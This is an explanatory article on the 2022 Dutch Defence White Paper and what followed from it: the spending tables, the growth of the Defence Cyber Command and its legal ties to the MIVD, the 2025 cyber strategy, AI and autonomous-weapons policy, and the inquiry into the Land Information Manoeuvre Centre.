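# The 2022 Dutch Defence White Paper: investment in cyber, AI and the Defence Cyber Command

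## The white paper and its money for cyber and information

The 2022 Dutch Defence White Paper (*Defensienota 2022*) sets out plans and funding for the Dutch armed forces. Minister of Defence Kajsa Ollongren and State Secretary for Defence Christophe van der Maat sent it to parliament on 1 June 2022 under the title "A stronger Netherlands, a safer Europe". They announced a permanent €5 billion increase in annual defence spending, by their account the largest investment in the armed forces since the end of the Cold War. Some of the money was for IT, intelligence, sensors, artificial intelligence (AI), and defensive and offensive cyber capabilities. The ministers also promised a larger and better Defence Cyber Command (DCC), the military unit for cyber operations.

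Parliament grants the funds for a Defensienota year by year through the defence budget; the paper itself is not a law and provides no money directly. Dutch cabinets tend to publish one some months after the governing parties sign a coalition agreement, and the previous one dated from 2018. The 2022 paper, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Sterker Nederland, veiliger Europa* (2022), has six chapters of measures, which the ministry calls action lines. The first covers support (ammunition, spare parts and maintenance). The next four cover the ministry as an employer, specialisms such as air and missile defence, European cooperation, and innovation (including space). Action line 6, "information-driven working and operations", covers cyber, IT, intelligence and AI.

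### Where the €5 billion came from

Most of the extra money in the white paper was agreed before Russia invaded Ukraine, although the paper appeared three months after the invasion. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Besluit aanbieding Defensienota 2022* (2022), an internal note dated the day before publication, gives the order of events. The coalition agreement of 15 December 2021 already contained an extra €3 billion a year for defence, with €1,850 million for strengthening the forces and €1,150 million for maintenance. In response to the invasion on 24 February 2022, the cabinet added €2 billion a year in its spring budget of 20 May, and it approved the white paper five days later.

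Therefore, 60% of the structural money (money that returns every year) was in place ten weeks before the invasion. In September 2022, Ollongren told the lower house's Defence committee that the ministry wrote the paper after the invasion but not as a reaction to it (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2022). Her claim is fair for the first €3 billion but less convincing for the other €2 billion, which her own officials attributed to the invasion.

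The ministry's growth table shows how the pieces add up, in millions of euros:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending before the new money | 14,091 | 13,215 | 13,310 | 13,094 | 12,762 |
| Coalition agreement | 500 | 1,900 | 4,100 | 4,200 | 3,000 |
| Coalition agreement, military intelligence | 17 | 36 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Spring budget 2022 | 0 | 400 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
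| Counted in from other budgets | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 14,808 | 15,751 | 19,382 | 19,566 | 18,034 |
| Share of GDP | 1.61% | 1.68% | 2.03% | 2.01% | 1.83% |

The ministers' summary gives a figure of €14.8 billion extra between 2022 and 2025, which is the sum of €10.7 billion in the coalition row and €4.1 billion in the spring budget row for those four years. Total defence spending in 2022 is also €14.8 billion, but this is a coincidence. The coalition row peaks at €4.2 billion in 2025 and then drops to €3 billion, because some of the early money was temporary. Spending without the additions was also due to shrink. As a result, the planned total for 2026 is only about €3.2 billion higher than in 2022, even though the structural increase is €5 billion.

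This is also why the Netherlands would meet NATO's norm of 2% of GDP for just two years. The Dutch Ministry of Defence said so openly, including in its English summary, *A Stronger Netherlands, a Safer Europe* (2022). In the internal note, ministry officials expected allies to keep complaining that the country was paying its fair share only temporarily.

### The budget for action line 6

A second table in the financial annex divides planned spending over the action lines. The totals in the last column are simple additions of the ministry's yearly figures, again in millions of euros:

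| Action line | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong support | 0 | 327 | 815 | 1,307 | 1,577 | 4,026 |
| 2. Good employer | 335 | 739 | 987 | 1,087 | 1,161 | 4,309 |
| 3. Specialisms | 0 | 521 | 957 | 1,020 | 2,107 | 4,605 |
| 4. European cooperation | 0 | 110 | 120 | 135 | 135 | 500 |
| 5. Innovation and new domains | 0 | 119 | 233 | 284 | 275 | 911 |
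| 6. Information-driven working and operations | 0 | 434 | 733 | 918 | 885 | 2,970 |
| All six | 335 | 2,250 | 3,845 | 4,751 | 6,140 | 17,321 |

Action line 6 gets nothing in 2022 and €2,970 million from 2023 to 2026. This is about 17% of the €17,321 million in the table and the fourth-largest amount among the six lines. Its share of each year's money is steady at roughly 19% from 2023 to 2025, then falls to 14% in 2026, when the money for specialisms more than doubles. Lines 5 and 6, the two most concerned with new technology, are the only ones whose funding falls between 2025 and 2026.

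Beneath the table, the Dutch Ministry of Defence warns that the yearly sums do not match the yearly budgets, so a single year's figures can mislead. Investment spending may be high in one year and low in the next, depending on when large payments fall. The available budget limits spending in any given year, and the ministry expects the two to match only over several years. In 2024 the six lines total €3,845 million, while the coalition agreement and spring budget provide €5,800 million of new money. In 2026 the plans total €6,140 million, against €5,000 million of new money.

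The ministry also cautions that the table leaves out some of the new money, which was still in the *Aanvullende Post*, a reserve in the national budget outside the ministry's own. Over the five years, the coalition and spring budget rows total €19.8 billion, about €2.5 billion more than the action lines. The annex does not say how much of this gap is the reserve. Action line 6 would be 15% of the €19.8 billion, rather than 17% of the action line total. Neither percentage is a forecast of what the ministry would spend.

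### How much of it is for cyber?

The white paper does not show how much money goes to cyber, AI or the DCC, because its table has no separate line for any of them. Action line 6 is broad, and cyber is only one of its five groups of measures, alongside command, intelligence, operations across several domains, and cooperation. The chapter also includes a joint maritime operations centre with Belgium, satellite communications, small remotely operated reconnaissance craft, and better archives so that the ministry can comply with the open government act. Treating the €2,970 million as a "cyber budget" would therefore greatly overstate the spending on cyber.

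Some digital money also falls outside the action line. The Military Intelligence and Security Service (MIVD), which works with the DCC on cyber operations, has its own row in the growth table, with €17 million in 2022, €36 million in 2023 and €72 million a year from 2024, or €269 million over the five years. In written answers to parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), ministers said the money was to strengthen the service generally and, more specifically, for cyber, economic security and the information-driven armed forces. They did not say how it would be divided. They added that the MIVD would get further structural money through the white paper itself, but gave no amount.

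The investment programme in annex 3 is more specific, but it does not fill the gap. It covers large projects over 15 years, in price bands that start at €25 million. The ministry lists 15 projects under IT. The most expensive is Grensverleggende IT (GrIT), the replacement of the ministry's IT infrastructure, at €250 million to €1 billion. The first phase of FOXTROT, a programme for secure communications mainly between ground units, is in the €100 million to €250 million band, as is a joint project for electronic attack. Most of the rest are for equipment such as radios, satellite ground terminals and navigation systems.

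Two entries mention cyber, in the abbreviation CEMA (cyber and electromagnetic activities). One is for the marines, at €25 million to €100 million. The other is for the air force, at €100 million to €250 million, and concerns reprogramming equipment in the Netherlands. There is no project for the Defence Cyber Command.

That is probably not in itself a sign of neglect. The ministry wrote that the command's readiness depends on highly qualified people rather than weapon systems, and salaries do not appear in a list of equipment projects. The one facility it did promise the DCC, a further developed cyber range for exercises, could easily cost less than €25 million. But the public plan therefore has neither a budget nor a project that outsiders could use to track the promise to strengthen the command "qualitatively and quantitatively" over four years.

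The reporting arrangements made this worse. In annex 4, the ministry listed the reports in which it would account for progress on each subject. For "IT and cyber" it listed only the *Defensieprojectenoverzicht*, the yearly overview of defence projects, which is poorly suited to tracking a unit without a large project. The evaluations planned under the same heading covered the IT foundation and information-driven operations, but none was on cyber alone.

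### What parliament asked

After publication, the Defence committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, put 118 written questions to the ministers, who answered on 26 August 2022. None was about how much money would go to cyber, AI or the DCC. The closest was a general question about staff. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, the ministers estimated that the whole organisation would grow by about 6,500 full-time posts. They could not yet divide these between the services, so they gave no figure for the DCC.

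The questions on digital plans were mostly about law and organisation. Members asked:

- whether the DCC would get authority to appoint its own staff. The ministers said yes, after a wider personnel reform that they expected to complete at the end of 2025.
- how information-driven operations fitted with privacy law. The ministers promised a policy within the existing legal and ethical limits and an assessment of its privacy risks. They would also use the findings of an independent inquiry into the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, an army data unit that the ministry had dissolved that April.
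- whether the law on the intelligence services needed permanent changes. A full revision was under way but would take years, and the cabinet was preparing a temporary act for investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes.
- how the Netherlands would work with NATO on cyber. It wanted a prominent role in a framework for offering cyber effects to NATO missions, with the capability itself always under national control.

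The ministers said little about AI in their answers. When asked how the chain of command would improve, they mentioned AI and data science as techniques to support decisions, alongside sensors and communications. They promised faster decision-making but did not say how much faster.

Members also worried that the new money would go unspent, because the ministry had struggled to spend large budgets before. The ministers pointed to quicker purchasing procedures and to a rule that lets the defence equipment fund carry unspent money into the next year. They called the early measures realistic because these relied on stored equipment and existing plans, citing howitzers, Patriot air defence, F-35 fighters, MQ-9 drones and Stinger missiles, none of which is an IT or cyber project. The purchases they had already brought forward by that summer were also aircraft, drones and ammunition.

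The committee debated the paper with both ministers on 14 September 2022. Much of the criticism drew on a review by academics that the committee had requested. According to members' summaries, the reviewers found no clear long-term goals and too few measurable elements. Raymond de Roon of the right-wing PVV also cited the review's point that nobody could judge whether the budget was enough for the plans unless the figures were properly substantiated. His complaint was about the whole paper, but action line 6 illustrates it well.

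Others thought the cabinet had spread the money too thinly in order to avoid quarrels between the services. The ministry had debated this beforehand. In their internal note, officials described a dilemma of "breadth versus depth" and a decision to strengthen the whole base while expanding a few chosen capabilities. Digital spending was part of the reason the Netherlands would not meet all of NATO's targets. The ministry expected the alliance to criticise it over the heavy and medium infantry brigades it was supposed to supply, but it also wanted to invest in staff, buildings, IT and the new domains of cyber, information and space.

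Derk Boswijk of the Christian Democrats attacked that choice. He argued that the paper favoured fighting at a distance, with missiles, drones, F-35s and cyber, while Ukraine showed that heavy ground forces were needed as well. Ollongren replied that the Netherlands would fill the gap together with Germany, and she named cyber as one of the specialisms the country could contribute.

Kati Piri, speaking for Labour and GreenLeft, asked what could be learned from the war about cyber threats. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, Ollongren answered that cyber was becoming a more prominent part of conflicts and that the white paper set money aside for the forces' own digital resilience. She also said that the military must sometimes be able to switch systems off so that it does not depend entirely on something vulnerable. She did not give an amount.

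She largely conceded the point about measurability. She called the paper a starting shot and promised a first set of performance indicators before that year's budget debate, though only for some important themes. By the following May she would show parliament how one integrated report could replace the many separate ones and cover where the ministry was heading as well as what it had done.

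## The expansion of the Defence Cyber Command

The Netherlands launched the Defence Cyber Command (DCC) in 2014, eight years before the white paper promised to enlarge it. In a Tweede Kamer document on the defence cyber strategy of the time, the ministry listed the launch among the steps that had laid the basis for military action in the digital domain, along with a larger computer emergency team, a stronger intelligence position for the MIVD, and a signals and cyber unit that the MIVD shares with the civilian intelligence service, the AIVD. Early funding was modest. The 2015 budget raised defence spending by €100 million a year from 2017, of which up to €9 million was for digital operations. The DCC probably received less than that, because other units also had a claim on the money.

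The command's role also narrowed. HCSS's *Cybercapaciteit Koninklijke Landmacht* (2021), a think tank's study of the army's cyber capability, described a shift from 2019 onwards away from tactical effects, which help a unit in the field, and towards strategic effects, which matter to a conflict as a whole. HCSS saw a gap that the army, navy and air force would have to fill themselves. In 2022, "expanding cyber" could therefore mean more people at the DCC or more cyber specialists in the services, and the ministry promised both. By January 2026 the army had its own battalion for cyber and electromagnetic activities, which is not under the DCC.

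### Staff, reservists, housing and training

The Dutch Ministry of Defence promised to expand the DCC over four years but set no target number of posts. That period ended in mid-2026, and how much the command has grown is not public.

The government withholds the DCC's staffing levels. In May 2026 the senate group of the Party for the Animals asked how many specialists the DCC needed and how many it was recruiting. The new defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), replied in June in *Nadere vragen inzake kabinetsreactie op het AIV-advies 'Hybride dreigingen en maatschappelijke weerbaarheid'* that such figures would reveal how ready the unit was, and that hostile states or criminals could misuse them. This is a reasonable argument for a unit that depends more on people than equipment, but it also means that outsiders cannot test her other claims. She acknowledged a structural shortage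 of cyber specialists and wrote that the ministry competes for them with other government bodies and the intelligence services. She also wrote, however, that there had so far been enough opportunities to attract talent, and she saw no reason to study compulsory service for specialists, an idea the party had raised.

In a lower house debate on the ministry's new cyber strategy in January 2026, Annabel Nanninga of the right-wing JA21 asked how many extra full-time posts the strategy required and when the ministry would fill them, according to the Tweede Kamer's record. State Secretary Gijs Tuinman answered only the second question, with "as soon as possible". Van Lanschot, a Christian Democrat member, said that defence staff were still leaving at a high rate and asked why cyber would be any different. Tuinman said he saw no exodus of cyber and IT staff. However, his figures covered reservists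 and the ministry's IT organisation, so they are weak evidence about the DCC's regular posts.

The white paper was more specific about reservists, giving a figure of 150 for cyber. These are civilians with jobs in IT or security who work part-time for the armed forces. By early 2026 the ministry had moved them from the general pool of reservists to the DCC, a change Tuinman said would help them form a community. He said their numbers were rising fast and gave the example of a recent initial training course in Breda, where 20 of the 36 people who passed were cyber reservists. He gave no total, so it is unclear whether the ministry has 150.

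Van Duijvenvoorde, a member for Forum for Democracy, doubted that reservists relieve the labour market, since an employer loses every hour that a specialist spends with the military. Tuinman replied that many Dutch people work 28 to 32 hours a week and have time to spare, and that the ministry had signed about 400 agreements with employers, covering reservists of all kinds. He conceded that some scarce occupations would come under pressure. The objection is probably strongest in a crisis, when a bank or telecom company needs its specialists at the same time as the DCC. To address this, the ministry considers whether military service would take each reservist away from a vital civilian job.

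The DCC was to use three temporary sites before moving to a new building near The Hague. Ministers did not mention the new building in the January debate or the June answers.

In the white paper, the Dutch Ministry of Defence promised to improve its cyber range, a closed network on which people can practise attacks and defence without touching real systems. It wanted more training on its own networks, cut off from the internet. Tuinman confirmed in 2026 that the ministry had a range and used it for exercises that would be impossible in a live environment, but he did not say what had changed since 2022. The Cyber Academy, which is meant to standardise training for each type of job, was still being set up that June, although Yeşilgöz-Zegerius stressed that the forces already trained capable specialists.

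### Who may do what

The white paper called the division of cyber roles within the ministry a problem and promised to review it. Four organisations were involved:

- The MIVD gathers intelligence on foreign cyber programmes and may disrupt hostile operations.
- The Defence Cyber Security Centre (DCSC) watches over the ministry's own networks and has rapid response teams for incidents.
- The DCC prepares and carries out military cyber operations, and runs a centre of expertise for the whole ministry.
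- The Marechaussee, the military police, examines digital evidence and can conduct cyber operations against crime.

When a military network is attacked, the DCSC has to contain the attack, the MIVD has to find out who was behind it, the Marechaussee may have a crime to investigate, and the government may want the DCC to respond. Without clear direction, they could easily get in each other's way, for example if one unit shuts down a server that another is watching.

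The most difficult boundary is between the DCC and the MIVD. Attacking a computer system requires knowledge of its weaknesses, which someone has to collect long before the attack is ordered. The Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2024), a letter Ollongren sent to parliament on 30 May 2024, states that cyber operations consist mostly of intelligence activities. The Wiv 2017, the law on the intelligence services, gives the powers for such activities to those services. The DCC is part of the armed forces, so although it may have the people and skills to enter a foreign network, in peacetime it depends on the MIVD's authority to do so.

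Cyber Mission Teams are the practical way around this. In them, DCC and MIVD staff work together under the Wiv 2017, so the same people can gather intelligence and prepare options for a military operation. Of the promises about the DCC, this one has the clearest public evidence of delivery. In the 2024 letter, the Ministerie van Defensie wrote that it was intensifying the cooperation, and in January 2026 Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans said that the DCC was operating under the Wiv more and more often. Neither statement gives the number of teams.

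There are roughly three levels of action, each with its own authority:

1. Gathering intelligence. A joint team works under the Wiv 2017, and an independent committee, the CTIVD, supervises whether the MIVD acts lawfully.
2. Disrupting a hostile operation. Article 73 of the Wiv 2017 allows the MIVD to act against an attacker, for instance by having a server that is part of the attack taken offline. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and no milder means may be available.
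3. Carrying out a military cyberattack. The government decides case by case, because what international law allows depends heavily on the circumstances. According to Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, the DCC can launch a counter-attack as a last resort, to ward off a hostile action or protect an essential interest of the state.

Intelligence services or the armed forces become involved only if an attack on the Netherlands threatens national security. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius gave the failure of vital sectors as an example. Civilian authorities respond to attacks below that level. The national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) remains in charge of crisis coordination until an attack is serious enough to count as a military act.

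The role of parliament is less clear, because Brekelmans described it inconsistently in the January debate. He first said that the usual parliamentary decision-making comes before a cyberattack with a large effect, as with any other military activity. A moment later he said that a mandate from parliament was desirable in some cases, depending on the context. Parliament also oversees the intelligence side differently, since ministers account for it behind closed doors in a committee on the intelligence and security services.

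### The temporary law and the readiness bill

Two independent reviews had criticised the Wiv 2017 before the white paper appeared. An evaluation committee chaired by Renée Jones-Bos concluded that the law did not suit the technical complexity and pace of the services' work, and the Court of Audit found that the law put the services' effectiveness under pressure. In the white paper, the Dutch Ministry of Defence concluded that the services could not use their powers well enough to detect threats, particularly in cyberspace. This was the reason for the plan to introduce a temporary act first and fully revise the Wiv later.

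In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, a letter to parliament, then foreign minister Hoekstra (2022) justified the two steps by arguing that the threat from countries such as Russia and China was too great to wait for the full revision. Even so, the temporary act only took effect on 1 July 2024, 25 months after the white paper. It gives the AIVD and MIVD more room to investigate and act against countries with an offensive cyber programme aimed at the Netherlands or its allies. The ministry, which wanted the change, expected them to work faster and better as a result. The full revision was still to come in January 2026, when Brekelmans described its rules on oversight and approval as very important.

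The act is about the intelligence services and does not give the DCC powers of its own. It helps the command indirectly, through the joint teams. The ministry began work on a separate law for the armed forces.

That work goes back partly to the inquiry into the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, which had called for a rethink of the forces' tasks. In September 2023 the ministry's chief information officer commissioned a study from the defence academy. *Tanden voor de Leeuw* ("Teeth for the Lion") (Ducheine, Pijpers and Zwanenburg, 2024) examined what the military would need to be fit for its task in the information environment. According to the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2024), one of the study's questions was whether the traditional division of the forces' work into three main tasks still made sense. Ministry officials received the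 study in April 2024 and found it very useful as building blocks for a law on readiness. Ministers sent it to parliament that December.

The resulting bill, the Wet op de defensiegereedheid (defence readiness act), was with the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, in January 2026. Brekelmans said that it mainly concerned the use of open-source (publicly available) information, which the armed forces could use only within tight limits. The bill would also give the ministry the legal task of securing its own systems. Both changes matter for preparation and defence, but they would not obviously allow the DCC to break into a foreign network without the MIVD.

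### The 2025 cyber strategy

The promised review of roles became part of a wider revision of the ministry's 2018 cyber strategy. The Ministerie van Defensie began the revision in 2023, and Ollongren told parliament to expect the result by the end of 2024. Her successor Brekelmans and Tuinman sent parliament the public version of the new *Defensie Cyberstrategie* (Defence Cyber Strategy) on 3 October 2025. The cover letter, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2025), cites an evaluation of the old strategy that found a need for clearer and more coherent direction of cyber capabilities. The white paper had identified much the same problem three years earlier.

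The outcome is closer coordination rather than a merger, and the DCSC, the MIVD and the Marechaussee all keep their own tasks. In the strategy, the Ministerie van Defensie gives the DCC two roles. As a military unit directly under the Chief of Defence, the country's highest-ranking officer, it prepares, directs and carries out cyber operations. As his "cyber staff element", it directs the deployment of cyber capabilities across the forces on his behalf. A separate joint headquarters, the Netherlands Joint Force Command, plans and directs military deployment as a whole, including cyber.

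This gives the DCC a say over the deployment of other units' capabilities. It is debatable whether the new arrangement is simpler, since the Joint Force Command assembles the overall picture of cyber threats and manages incidents that cross domains, while the MIVD is to set up a Cyber Fusion Cell to collect, analyse and share threat information. Brekelmans defended the spread of cyber units across the services, arguing that a separate "cyber column" would make it harder to combine cyberattacks with operations on land or in the air, for example by cutting an opponent's electricity before troops move in.

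The larger change is the ministry's announced plan for a "permanent proactive" deployment of the command, with more offensive counter-pressure against states that keep attacking Dutch networks. The aim is to disrupt their activities or make their tools unusable while avoiding escalation. In the debate, Brekelmans described the plan more cautiously, as recognising threats earlier, training for offensive action and, where needed, taking up positions in advance, which presumably means gaining access to networks. An actual attack would still require a separate decision.

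The new strategy did not come with a budget, so the DCC, which had no budget line in the white paper, still had no public growth budget. The Ministerie van Defensie wrote that military cyber operations would need extra resources beyond the investments already planned, and that it would look for the money in the budgets of the units involved. When Nanninga asked how much, Brekelmans replied that the strategy was feasible within existing budgets, that further growth depended on what the next cabinet made available, and that he could not give an amount.

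The ministry wanted to decide centrally which cyber posts to fill first, offer suitable pay, and possibly create a separate form of appointment for military cyber personnel, with different medical requirements. It also intended to automate some labour-intensive cyber work, partly with AI. The ministry plans to evaluate the strategy every two years, so the first evaluation would be due in late 2027.

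Cooperation with allies continued as in 2022, with the Netherlands offering NATO cyber effects under national control. A NATO commander can request such an effect but does not get command of the Dutch team or access to its methods. The new strategy requires the forces to coordinate cyber operations with NATO's plans and allies' operations, and adds a network of military cyber liaison officers. The Netherlands also takes part each year in two NATO exercises, Locked Shields and Cyber Coalition. Within the European Union, it joined a project for rapid response teams, and in November 2022 it joined a network through which military computer emergency teams share information about threats, as Hoekstra reported.

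### Can the command act when needed?

In January 2026, Van Lanschot said that the DCC had existed for about ten years to carry out offensive operations, but that the law still prevented it from doing so independently. He asked whether it would soon be able to prepare and execute them on its own. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, Brekelmans did not answer yes or no. He said that existing powers were broadly sufficient to carry out the strategy, apart from the two laws under revision, and that the forces should make full use of the room they had. He also pointed to the joint teams with the MIVD.

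The minister's reply is defensible if the purpose is to have a Dutch cyber operation ready, whichever organisation's powers make it possible, but less convincing if the purpose is to give the Chief of Defence a weapon of his own. In an earlier debate in the Tweede Kamer, another member asked how the Chief of Defence could be sure of keeping the DCC's options at his disposal if its people worked more and more in Cyber Mission Teams with the MIVD. An intelligence service often prefers to stay unnoticed in a network and keep listening, while a commander may want to disable the same network, which would probably end the access. Joint teams make it easier to discuss that choice but do not remove the need to make it.

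There is little public evidence of what the DCC can do. Its clearest known deployment was defensive. For the 2025 NATO summit in The Hague, the DCC and the ministry's IT organisation built a "cyber shield" with private security companies. Tuinman said they had kept the network closed fairly well during heavy attacks. Ministers named no offensive operation in the debate or in the June answers, which is unsurprising because disclosing one could reveal how it worked.

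Ministers have been inconsistent about comparisons with other countries. Brekelmans said in January that the Netherlands was in a leading group in cyber. Five months later, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius called Dutch capabilities high-quality but declined to compare them with those of specific hostile states, because this would reveal operational strength. In the strategy, the Ministerie van Defensie admitted that deterrence in cyberspace was having too little effect, as states and groups linked to them kept threatening vital services.

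## Information-driven operations and AI

All of action line 6 was based on information-driven operations (*informatiegestuurd optreden*, or IGO), which means gathering, processing and sharing data faster than an opponent so that commanders can base their decisions on better information. In the white paper, the Dutch Ministry of Defence described this as a necessity because Dutch troops could face opponents who used information technology to become faster and more powerful. AI had a small and vaguely defined role in these plans.

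### From sensor to decision

A Dutch battalion on NATO's eastern flank might need to find out whether an opponent has moved artillery into a forest. Doing so would involve four steps, and the ministry planned to fund each of them.

1. **Collecting data.** A drone films the forest while a receiver on the ground picks up radio signals. The ministry would buy new sensors and small, remotely operated reconnaissance craft for land, sea and air. Under another action line, it would double its capacity of MQ-9s, a large type of drone.
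2. **Turning data into information.** Software compares the new images with older ones and marks what has changed. An analyst then checks whether the marks are guns or farm machinery. For this step the ministry promised more analysts to support commanders, and intelligence processes that would produce reliable results in real time.
3. **Sharing it.** The battalion, its headquarters and a German unit nearby all need the result. The plans included an earlier start for FOXTROT, the secure communications programme, as well as satellite capacity, new mobile equipment and better links with allies' systems.
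4. **Deciding.** The commander sees the guns, friendly troops and nearby villages on one screen, and chooses whether to fire, move or keep watching. The ministry would modernise command software and turn its operations centre into a permanent operational headquarters.

AI could help most with the second and fourth steps. Sensors quickly produce more images than analysts can look at, so software that picks out the few worth checking saves a lot of time. AI can also set out a commander's options. These are typical military uses of AI, but the ministry did not commit to either.

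Action line 6 of the white paper promised two measures on AI. Under the heading of command, the ministry wrote that it would integrate technologies such as data science and AI into its processes, "with an eye to" legal and ethical considerations. It wanted to turn data quickly into information that helps commanders decide. Under intelligence, it would build up capacity for new subjects such as data science and AI faster. The chapter gives no AI budget, target or list of systems, so almost any pilot project could count as keeping these promises.

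The ministers mentioned AI briefly in their written answers of August 2022, but did not make this more concrete. Elsewhere in the white paper, the ministry hoped that automation would reduce the need for labour, at first mainly in support work. People could then concentrate on what the ministry did not want machines to take over, such as empathy and ethical judgement. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, when members asked how much labour this would save, the ministers said they could not put a number on it.

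### Human judgement and autonomous weapons

The army also planned to invest in autonomous systems and robots, and the Defence committee asked how this fitted with international law. The ministers answered that any use of autonomous weapons must comply with the law and that people must retain their judgement when the forces use them. They referred members to a policy letter of 17 June 2022 from the Ministeries van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022).

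In that letter the cabinet responded to two advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law. They had recommended a ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for partially autonomous ones under "meaningful human control". The cabinet agreed to work for an international ban, for example through a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This was a change of position, since the Netherlands had long been among the countries that wanted to clarify existing law without committing to a ban.

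The argument for a ban rests on the law of war, which requires anyone who plans, orders or carries out an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions and weigh whether the attack is proportionate. The cabinet considered human control necessary for people to keep making those judgements. The main argument for allowing some autonomy is speed. A hypersonic missile, for instance, may arrive before anyone can react, and the cabinet accepted that the forces needed partially autonomous weapons.

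The boundary is harder to place because countries have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The cabinet feared that a broad definition could outlaw Patriot and Goalkeeper, a naval gun used against incoming missiles. The Netherlands already had both. A narrow definition would have little effect. The cabinet also declined to define meaningful human control, arguing that a missile approaching a ship on the open sea calls for different limits from a chaotic battle in a crowded city. That is a good reason not to set a single rule, but the lack of a definition makes the policy difficult for outsiders to test.

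A committee within the ministry, known as the AIRCW, checks whether new weapons comply with international law, and the minister then decides whether the forces may use them. The committee publishes its advice without commercially confidential or operational details. The cabinet said it would explore giving the committee a basis in law, but rejected a general obligation on states to publish such reviews in full.

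A ban on fully autonomous weapons would probably not cover most of the AI in the white paper. Software that recommends a target to an officer does not fire anything, so it is not a fully autonomous weapon, even if the officer has only seconds to check the recommendation. The ministers did not explain in their August answers how much time or information the officer should have. They did say that an armed MQ-9 drone would not count as autonomous because a person controls it remotely.

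### The Land Information Manoeuvre Centre

The ministry had a recent reason to stress legal limits. In March 2020, just after Covid-19 reached the Netherlands, the army set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC). It brought together staff from several units to collect and analyse information about the pandemic for the army and civilian authorities. The army also saw a chance to experiment with information-driven operations. *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought"), the report of the independent Onderzoekscommissie LIMC, later examined how this went wrong.

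The unit first studied the situation in healthcare and later turned to disinformation. It wrote 87 reports and distributed them within the ministry and, until the end of August 2020, outside it. That November, the newspaper NRC published an article headlined "How Defence keeps an eye on its own population". The ministry's data protection officer, an independent internal supervisor, began an investigation, and on 27 November the minister halted the unit's collection and analysis of information. The officer concluded that the unit had no legal basis for processing personal data (Ministerie van Defensie, 2021).

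The minister acknowledged to parliament that there was no basis for the activities, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, and in May 2021 apologised to the people whose statements the unit had collected. Belhaj, a member for the liberal party D66, said in the same debate that the ministry had rolled out a military operation on Dutch territory under the guise of an experiment. The house adopted her motion for an independent inquiry. The government first sent an internal timeline instead, and Ollongren did not agree to an outside investigation until February 2022.

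Ollongren appointed Harm Brouwer to lead the commission on 1 July 2022, a month after the white paper and three months after the ministry had dissolved the LIMC. Brouwer was a former chair of the CTIVD, which supervises the intelligence services. Ollongren sent the commission's report to parliament in January 2023.

The Onderzoekscommissie LIMC concluded that the army was allowed to create the unit but not to have it do this work. Deploying the armed forces requires a legal basis, and the LIMC had none. The work would have been unlawful even if the unit had never handled personal data, because the forces had in effect deployed themselves in the Netherlands for eight months.

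The commission's privacy findings were milder than the newspaper headline suggested. It found no evidence that analysts searched for particular individuals or kept profiles of them. Most processing took place in a media monitoring tool that gave analysts summarised results, and the commission estimated that the scale of the processing was limited. The reports on healthcare contained no personal data, but those on disinformation did, including political opinions that people had expressed publicly and that appeared in news articles.

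Several people could have intervened earlier. Lawyers warned about serious problems, but army leaders did not take the warnings seriously enough, and officials informed the minister too late. There was considerable distance between the army staff in Utrecht and the ministry in The Hague, and the pandemic left everyone short of time. The unit kept operating while officials spent months discussing a formal request for military support from the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security.

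However, the commission partly took the army's side. It found the healthcare information useful and had no objection in principle to lending military analysts to civilian authorities. It also thought the law no longer suited a world of constant cyberattacks and disinformation without open war, and that the forces had to face new threats under old rules.

All this affected a new army unit announced in the white paper. The unit would combine support for commanders, intelligence, cyber resilience, electronic warfare and "communication and engagement". The ministry promised to take the inquiry's lessons into account before it started setting up the unit, which ruled out a start before January 2023. Neither of the ministry's two letters on the follow-up that year mentions the unit. The army's later battalion for cyber and electromagnetic activities has some of the same tasks, but it is unclear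 whether it is the unit the ministry planned in 2022.

### Practising with personal data

A unit that has to recognise foreign disinformation campaigns needs to practise on posts, messages and news reports, which are full of people's names and opinions. European privacy law applies to that material even when anyone can read it online, so the army needs a legal basis to process it, even for training.

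Dutch policy distinguishes readiness, which includes training, from deployment. The government can authorise a deployment, but no such decision covers a training exercise. The forces need to practise before a conflict, yet they may not be able to do so properly until one has begun.

The commission recommended making full use of existing law first, and in its response of January 2023 the Ministerie van Defensie adopted two practical solutions:

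- **Simulation.** In a closed environment, soldiers can work with fictional people and posts. This needs no separate legal basis, and in principle they can safely play out any scenario. The question is whether such an exercise is realistic enough to be useful. The ministry began a four-year feasibility study, for which the research institute TNO made a first inventory of the options.
- **Temporary work at the MIVD.** The intelligence services are exempt from the act that implements European privacy law in the Netherlands. Soldiers who work under the MIVD's authority and the Wiv 2017 can therefore gain experience with real data. The commission thought this the most realistic short-term solution, although it probably suits individuals and small teams better than an entire brigade.

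The case for wider powers is that neither solution fully replaces training by ordinary units in the real information environment. The commission agreed that the ministry should work on legislation for processing personal data where necessary. It also recommended rethinking the forces' main tasks and the distinction between readiness and deployment, because opponents constantly try to influence and disrupt the country.

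It attached conditions, though. Parliament had to take part in the decision, and the outcome must not be a third intelligence service alongside the AIVD and MIVD. Experiments needed a plan with safeguards and a risk assessment, and lawyers had to be involved from the start. These conditions address the central privacy objection, which is that an army allowed to analyse its own population's messages for practice can easily end up monitoring them, as the LIMC had done when it moved from healthcare to disinformation.

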